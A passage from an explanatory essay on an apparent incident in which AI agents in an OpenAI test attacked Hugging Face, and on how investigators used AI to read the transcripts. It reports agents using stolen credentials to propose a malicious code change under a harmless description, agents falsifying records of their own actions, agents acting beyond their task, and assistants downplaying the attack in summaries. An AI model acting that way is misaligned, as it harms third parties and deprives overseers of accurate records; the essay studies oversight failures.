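An optimist could draw the opposite lesson from the same experiments. A single agent with all the information scored 80.7% and a group with split information scored 30.1%, so a company should give one AI access to every department's records. GM had the trooper's report, the airbag design and the drawings of both ignition switches somewhere in its files, and an AI could have read them all, though no engineer would have.

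AI models can read far faster than people. METR and Redwood's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them several million tokens long. (A token is a word or part of one.) If the transcripts average one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person who reads 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute with GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, reading all the transcripts once would take just over three minutes.

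Their investigation is good evidence that AI can help people make sense of records on this scale. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and reconstructed much of what the agents had done. They judged that doing this in six days without AI would have been completely infeasible.

But they already knew there had been an attack and roughly when, so their success doesn't show that an AI would find a hazard nobody suspects. Their AI assistants also made mistakes that took a while to catch. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The assistant that summarized this did not clearly call it malicious or deceptive. A second assistant thought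 the summary might have made the behavior sound too concerning, since other agents had approved it.

The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and so did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no deliberately misleading analysis but said it could not rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. A company has less protection when one model does the work, keeps the records and reads them than when a separate system does each task.

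AIs that read for people also produce more text for people to read. The assistants in this investigation wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take a person more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. The investigators could only spot-check the analysis, and they found that it was hard to follow and often left out the most important findings.

Volume is a poor excuse for missing the attack itself, however. By the afternoon of July 11, METR estimates, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face. If someone at OpenAI had opened ten of them at random, the chance that none of the ten concerned the attack would have been

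0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The messages were full of abbreviations and hard to interpret without context, so a reader might have needed help to understand them. But finding something alarming would have taken minutes. OpenAI lacked a person who knew that there was a board to look at.

### Does a record no one has read count as knowledge?

The text of the message board was already on OpenAI's system on July 12, but apparently no person there had read it. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, and the outside investigators began studying the records on July 29. The agents certainly had the information on July 12, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorized. Whether OpenAI knew about the attack that day therefore depends on whether the agents count as part of OpenAI.

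A good argument for counting unread records as knowledge is that otherwise a company can avoid knowing about a hazard by not looking, as GM's employees did when they took no notes. The argument against is that no one can stop a test or warn others because of a message they haven't read, and that a large company's files contain a complaint about almost everything.

One way to classify a hazard is by what the records contain. If whoever wrote a record recognized the danger and stated it clearly, the hazard was "not passed on", whether the writer was a programmer with a notebook or an AI agent. If several records each contain part of the information about the danger, the hazard was "unassembled". If a reader would need long analysis to see any danger in the records, the hazard was "unknown but findable". The trial conversations with the flattering GPT-4o probably belong in this last group, since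 they must have contained flattery that no one had yet identified as a problem.

By this standard, the danger to Hugging Face was "not passed on" from July 11, because the agents had written down what they were doing and nobody was reading it. A reader would also have needed the authority to stop the test and a rule for when to stop it. OpenAI's staff read the evidence on June 27, but the test continued.
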